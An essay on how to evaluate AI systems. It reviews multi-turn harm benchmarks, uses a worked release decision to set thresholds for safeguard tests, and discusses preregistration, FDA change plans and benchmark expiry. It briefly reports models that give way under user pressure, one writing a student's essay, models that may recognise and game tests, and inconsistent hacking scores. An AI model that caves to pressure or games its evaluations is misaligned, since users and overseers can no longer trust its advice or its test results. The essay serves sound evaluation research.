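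Participants in a study by Rao and colleagues said that AI use after release is hard to study and that the incentives to study it are poor. Reading users' conversations can invade their privacy, and pop-up surveys mostly attract people who are unhappy. One participant said that an organisation could take months to approve even a low-risk field study. Others said that companies had little reason to report incidents and that customers might not pay for monitoring. Some named Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect as problems even where incentives were well designed. The study did not measure how often each problem occurs.

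Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers, which may mean researchers have neglected the subject. The report leaves out society-wide measures such as economic trends, so its last category covers less than its name suggests.

Rao and colleagues link the category name "human flourishing" to the AI Action Plan, which also called for removing references to diversity and misinformation. Under this heading, they quote a participant who asked how to tell whether certain groups suffer more adverse events than others. The question of unequal harm therefore remained in a government report, under a more politically acceptable name.

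### Effects that build up over many conversations

Most tests of chatbots score a single answer to a single message. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's replies encourage the user to rely on it instead of on friends. A test of single replies would give it a score of 98%. Someone who receives 30 replies a day would see about 18 such remarks in a month, and the test can't measure their combined effect on a lonely person. It would also miss a model that answers well at first but gives way when the user insists.

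*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests whole conversations to catch more of this. It compiles 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, some describing helpful behaviour and others harmful behaviour. Each criterion has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. One AI model plays the user for up to six messages, following a plan to put pressure on the model under test, and another AI model judges the result. Testing ten models produced 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

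In one of them, the simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra whether to leave a secure job for a better one in a more expensive city. Terra first offered a way to compare the two. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer". When challenged, it admitted it had been too certain and went back to weighing the options. A test that scored only the first or last reply would have missed the lapse. Some people might welcome a blunt answer, so calling it a failure involves a judgement about how much an assistant should decide for its user.

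The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote an entire essay for a student with a deadline, although it later refused to invent citations.

The simulated user was trying to provoke a failure, so these percentages do not estimate how often ordinary users meet such behaviour. GPT-5.6 Luna judged every conversation, including its own, and the two GPT-5.6 models took the top two places on both kinds of criteria. They may have deserved to, but the rankings would have been more convincing with a judge from a company that had no model in the test. In a small sample, the judge agreed with the majority of outside experts 83.3% of the time. The experts considered the tests' example conversations adequate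 in only 20 of 33 assessments.

A school choosing an AI tutor could use the learning results as a warning, but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did not test the special learning modes that some companies offer. They also acknowledge that they measured the models' behaviour as a proxy for its effects on people, and that a short conversation cannot show dependence or a gradual loss of skill. Researchers would have to follow real students for at least a school term to find out whether they learn less.

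## Choosing questions by starting from the decision

A school that has to choose an AI tutor before September cannot wait for a study that follows students through the year. It can ask what it could find out by then, and which of those findings would change its choice. A company deciding whether to release a model with a given set of safeguards can work in the same way:

1. Name the person who will decide and the options open to that person.
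2. Write down which results would change the choice.
3. List questions that could produce such results.
4. Estimate each question's value, cost and delay.
5. Keep a mix of strictly scored questions and questions that need judgement.
6. Commit to an action for each result before seeing any of them.
7. After the decision, check the tests against what happens in use.

The procedure as a whole is a proposal. Regulators and researchers have tried some of the steps separately, but others are supported only by argument.

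### From options to thresholds

Suppose a company's new model is good at hacking, and its safeguards may or may not stop criminals from using it. The chief executive can release the model now, offer it only to vetted organisations, or delay it for six months while staff strengthen the safeguards. The losses are invented and match those in the earlier release example.

| Option | Loss if the safeguards hold | Loss if they fail |
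|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 |
| Restrict access | 2 | 35 |
| Delay | 5 | 5 |

If p is the chance that the safeguards fail, the expected losses are 100p for release, 2 + 33p for restricted access and 5 for delay. Release and restricted access have equal expected losses when p is 2/67, or about 3%. Restricted access and delay have equal expected losses when p is 3/33, or about 9%. The chief executive should therefore release the model if p is below 3%, restrict it if p is between 3% and 9%, and delay it if p is above 9%. Her initial estimate is 10%, so without more evidence she should delay.

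The evaluator has to know whose thresholds these are. At OpenAI, for example, an evaluator who spoke only to the Safety Advisory Group might learn what would change the group's advice but not what would change the leadership's decision. Another reason to name a decision-maker early is that US intelligence forecasts that no office was responsible for went largely unused, though the evidence for this comes mainly from interviews.

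Writing down the thresholds is easier to justify, because a test that cannot change a decision does not help anyone make it. Converting real test results into a probability such as 3% is harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* outlines one way a hypothetical developer could do it. Testers estimate how much effort attackers need to get past the safeguards. A model of attackers' behaviour converts this into an estimate of how much misuse the safeguards would prevent, and the developer compares the remaining risk with a limit. Outsiders can then dispute each assumption separately, but the result still depends on rough estimates of how many attackers there are and how persistent they would be.

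### Putting a price on each question

Evaluators can find candidate questions by asking specialists what would change their minds, as the conditional-trees study did. AI models may be able to help. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a 2023 forecasting event where half the participants wrote smaller questions that might inform a large one, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half rated these questions alongside some from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. On average they found the model's questions more informative, though the paper stresses that the trial was small.

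In the table below, a test's "accuracy" is both the share of failing safeguards it detects and the share of sound ones it passes. "Value" is the value of information, calculated as in the earlier example. A six-month delay loses 5 units, so each week of waiting loses about 0.2.

| Candidate question | Accuracy | Value | Price plus waiting | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model score on a public set of hacking puzzles? | Unrelated to the safeguards | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
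| How many of 500 stored prohibited requests does it refuse? | 60% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Can an outside team get past the safeguards within two weeks and complete a realistic attack? | 80% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Does anyone get past the safeguards in a six-month pilot? | 95% | 3.8 | 5.3 | −1.5 |

The pilot would give the best answer, but the company would lose more by waiting for it than it could expect to gain. The two-week attack is the best single choice. Also counting refusals adds only about 0.2 in value, even if the two tests' errors are unrelated, because the attack has already removed much of the uncertainty.

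Real evaluators have no agreed way to fill in such a table. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on the most advanced models. EU law allows a regulator to demand a test only if the test's burden is in proportion to its purpose. Mougan and colleagues would judge how informative a test is by whether it is realistic, rigorous, closely tied to the risk and able to detect changes in performance. They count money, time, computing power and interference with the company's business as its burden. They found no settled method for weighing the information against the burden.

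They suggest starting with the least burdensome tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Their example uses three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval points the model to the code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work but takes more effort to set up, and CyberGym covers many more flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval unless there were signs of higher risk.

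This screening is sensible if a failure reflects the model's real limits, but it might not. One model scored 5% when Meta ran a set of hacking tests and later scored 100% when other researchers tested it. *From More to Better*, which grew out of a 2026 roundtable of academics and data scientists at technology companies, suggests checking any screening method by giving the full test to a random sample of the cases it rejects. Here, that would mean running CyberGym on a few of the models HonestCyberEval cleared.

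### Combining scores with judgement

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score for refusing prohibited ones. The company could prevent this by also counting how often the model refuses legitimate requests from security professionals. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) call this use of several measures that constrain each other "metrics pluralism" in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*. For hiring software, they would measure how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it works equally well on applicants from other places or periods. They oppose combining such measures into one score, because a gain on one can hide a loss on another.

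The chief executive still has to make one choice, and if the measures disagree, she could emphasise whichever favours a launch. So the company should also decide in advance how to combine them. For example, it might let a serious failure on one measure block the release even if the others look good.

Some questions need a person's judgement. If the outside team fails to complete its attack, specialists can judge whether it would have succeeded with another week. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes a similar combination of benchmarks, automated graders and experts for medical AI. Its safety assessment covers what a person might do after reading an answer, even an accurate one, and how likely and severe the resulting harm would be, which an exact-match score can't measure. According to the paper, it is nearly impossible for any method to fully capture how useful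 an answer is to a particular person.

In the example, the company could ask five outside specialists to read the test results and each estimate the probability that the safeguards will fail. Their estimates would bear more directly on the decision than the attack result, which is easy to score. There is good evidence that simple scores can mislead and that experts whose forecasts aren't scored are often overconfident, but little evidence about how best to combine scores with expert estimates.

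### Deciding before the results arrive

The chief executive could now sign a rule that the company delays release if the outside team completes the attack. If the team fails, the company bases its decision on the specialists' median estimate: release below 3%, restricted access from 3% to 9%, and delay above 9%.

US medical-device regulation already applies this idea. A manufacturer that wants to significantly change the AI in an authorised device normally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the original device. According to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, the methods and pass marks for checking them, and their benefits and risks. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer plans to speed up software that highlights possible cancers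 without letting its accuracy fall below a set level. A retrained version is 20% faster and equally accurate, so the manufacturer can introduce it without a new application. If the manufacturer also wants to change the dose of the imaging drug, which isn't in the plan, it has to apply again.

A company has used such a plan for Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs from chest scans. Under the plan, a new version's sensitivity and specificity could each be at most 10 percentage points lower than the old version's. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, 2026). Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Chance could explain these gains, but the data ruled out a fall of 10 points, so the new version passed.

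This shows that a company can fix a rule in advance and apply it to a real product, but it is weaker evidence that the rule was good. A version that missed somewhat more patients could also have passed, company staff took part in the study, and the rule concerned diagnoses rather than whether patients avoided unnecessary biopsies. Using the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but a manufacturer that tried many updates on them would eventually find one that passed by luck.

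The FDA calls these plans "fully optional", and its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is worded as recommendations, although Gasser and colleagues present the plans as a requirement. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More manufacturers may use them now, since the FDA only finalised its guidance that December. The plans also depend on a regulator who reads them and can insist on a new application. An AI company that writes its own rule can usually change it. The Decoder notes that OpenAI reserves the option to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.

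Researchers can also commit to a test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tried its method on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, the researchers registered the data, the 11 configurations, the rules for excluding answers and the thresholds for interpreting the results. They then ran the registered tests on six models that came out later. The study shows that committing in advance is practical, but no release depended on the outcome, so it doesn't show that a company would keep to its commitment under commercial pressure.

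Small choices that researchers leave open before a test can change its result considerably. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to specify how they will treat refused or malformed answers and to record the prompts they tried first. Suppose a model receives 100 prohibited requests, refuses 70, gives 20 harmless answers and gives 10 harmful ones. It gave harmful answers to 10% of all requests but to 33% of those it answered. A company that had not decided beforehand which figure to report could publish whichever looked better.

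*Evaluation Cards* offers a place to publish such choices. Each card combines a benchmark's description, a test run's settings and details of the model. A summary view shows non-specialists what the test measures, its main caveat and its intended use, and a research view lists missing settings and differences between reported scores. The cards don't grade developers. The wider framework covers decisions and commitments made before a test, but it leaves most of these to linked preregistrations.

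Those links are missing so far. When the cards' makers applied the format to 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, the preregistration field was empty every time. The field is voluntary, so some researchers may have registered a plan without linking it. But the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the format calls for, and 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% limit in about half of the cases. A card can make an omission obvious to a buyer or regulator, but they still have to care enough to ask for the missing information.

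### Expiry dates and checks after release

The Hubble Space Telescope passed its tests before launch in 1990, then sent back blurred pictures. The instruments used to check its mirror's shape were wrongly calibrated, and NASA had no effective independent check. Gasser and colleagues use this example to argue that overseers should regularly examine the tests as well as the AI systems. They propose periodic independent reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, and "sunset clauses", under which a benchmark expires unless someone shows that it still works. Reviewers would look for sudden saturation, shrinking differences between leading models, test questions in training data, and scores that improve when real outcomes do not.

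These are arguments by analogy, and nobody has yet shown that expiry dates lead to better decisions about AI. A fixed date may also come too late. Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, was saturated the first time the institute used it. A better rule would be for a test to expire after a year or once several models reach the top score, whichever comes first. The rule also has to cover what happens if no replacement is ready. A company could keep its stronger safeguards in place until there is one, which would give it a reason to help pay for a better test.

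A model's test results can go out of date even if the test is still good. The UK AI Security Institute points out that other people may release new software for running AI agents or find new ways around safeguards, which would change what users can do with a model already on the market. The institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore recommends that developers plan regular reassessments as part of the case for release.

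The company in the example can learn very little from one release about whether its specialists' estimate was right. The safeguards have a 97% chance of holding if the true chance of failure is 3%, and still a 90% chance if it is 10%, so a year without a failure is only weak evidence that the estimate wasn't far too low. The company can learn faster from events that happen more often, such as outsiders finding ways around the safeguards. It could pay them to report what they find and record how long each one took. If the test team needed 80 hours and outsiders regularly need five, the test made the safeguards look too strong, and the company can tighten them before anyone causes serious harm.

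### What cheap AI forecasts could change

Precise questions about policy take a lot of work to write. Norway's defence research establishment ran a three-year forecasting tournament with 1,375 participants for less than half the cost of a year of one researcher's work. Writing its 240 questions accounted for most of that cost, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*. AI models can now write questions in bulk and forecast the answers, without the entertaining topics or leaderboards that help keep human forecasters involved.

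The company could therefore ask for separate forecasts under each of its three options. With four kinds of harm and three deadlines, that makes 36 questions. Answering that many would tire a panel of specialists, but an AI system could answer them all. The staff could repeat the exercise whenever they changed a safeguard.

Questions that are easy to generate can still be the wrong ones. In one informal experiment, AI models broke down twelve broad questions about AI strategy into smaller ones. Some of these were insightful, but they were often about outdated AI systems or saturated benchmarks, or had deadlines too early to be interesting. A person had to choose the best questions and correct these faults. The company will also be able to check only about a third of the 36 forecasts, because those for options it rejects will never resolve.

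An AI forecast may also lead people to stop looking for better evidence. At a 10% chance of failure, the two-week attack is worth 1.7 units and costs 0.7. If the forecast persuades the chief executive that the chance is only 2%, the attack is worth about 0.65, slightly less than it costs, so she will skip it. This is reasonable if the forecast deserves that much trust. But *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows mathematically that advice can make final decisions worse even when the decision-maker interprets it correctly, because she checks less to save effort. She benefits from the saved effort, but the people a bad release would harm do not. The paper recommends that organisations record both what people decide and which further checks they make after receiving AI advice.

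### Objections

Making a release depend on a score gives the company a stronger reason to game it. Volkswagen's engineers, with a similar incentive, wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. AI models may also recognise a test without anyone designing them to. Keeping some test cases secret makes gaming harder, as does having a second evaluator, whom the company does not pay, repeat the test with new cases after release. These measures are better than removing the consequences, because developers already compete over scores that no release depends on, and a test without consequences protects nobody. But they will catch only some gaming, so the most dangerous decisions should never depend on a single score.

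Decision-makers may also refuse to say what would change their minds, because stating a threshold limits their freedom and may reveal options they want to keep secret. An evaluator can instead show them three invented reports, one reassuring, one mixed and one alarming, and ask what they would do after reading each. If the answer is the same every time, the test isn't worth running for this decision. The company could also give its decision rule to its board or an outside auditor and publish it after the release.

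Some participants in the roundtable behind *From More to Better* warned that asking for too much detail produces false precision, or careless answers from annoyed colleagues. One compromise was to ask colleagues for a few facts and do some useful work for them in return. For instance, an evaluator could ask only for the options and the thresholds, then use them to calculate how large the test needs to be.

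Judged questions bring back the bias that strict scoring was supposed to remove. For a company that picks its own specialists, this is the most serious objection, because it can choose people who rarely object to a launch. Someone else should choose the specialists, who should write down their probabilities before they discuss the case. The organiser can also ask them related questions that will resolve within months, and give less weight to those who do badly. These steps don't remove bias completely, but someone also used judgement to decide which 500 requests went into the refusal test, and that choice is harder to notice when the result is reported as a percentage.

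An evaluator who works backward from one client's decision may ignore whatever the client ignores. A company deciding whether to release a model might count lost sales and lawsuits but not the cost to a hospital that has to strengthen its defences. A regulator or a group of hospitals could apply the same procedure to their own losses, which would probably produce a different threshold and different questions. Funders could also reserve part of an evaluation budget for questions chosen by outsiders whom the decision affects.

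### Measures with no decision attached

Some measures are worth funding before anyone can name the decision they will inform. Suppose a yearly measure costs 1 unit, and each of 20 organisations has a 10% chance of using it to improve a decision by 1 unit. Its expected value is 2, twice its cost, yet no organisation would pay for it alone, because each expects to gain only 0.1. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a real example. METR used it to study the pace of Anthropic's progress, though nobody had designed its benchmarks for that purpose.

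The case for general measures is especially strong when nobody can make the measurement later. If a school system starts testing students' unaided writing only after most of them have used AI for years, it will have no earlier results for comparison. General measures can also reveal a problem that no decision-maker has thought to ask about.

Companies sometimes run experiments purely to learn. *From More to Better* reports that Netflix tests some changes it will not launch whatever the result, for example to check its models of how customers behave. An AI evaluator might run an expensive laboratory trial on an old model, whose release is no longer in question, to find out whether cheap written tests predict what people can do.

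Almost any benchmark might be useful one day, so funders need a way to decide which ones to reject. They could favour benchmarks that many different people could use, and whose results stay comparable from year to year and would be hard to reconstruct later. After three years, they could ask whether anyone had used a benchmark's results to make a decision, test a cheaper measure or notice a new problem. If nobody had, they should stop funding it, unless a gap in the record would be a serious loss.
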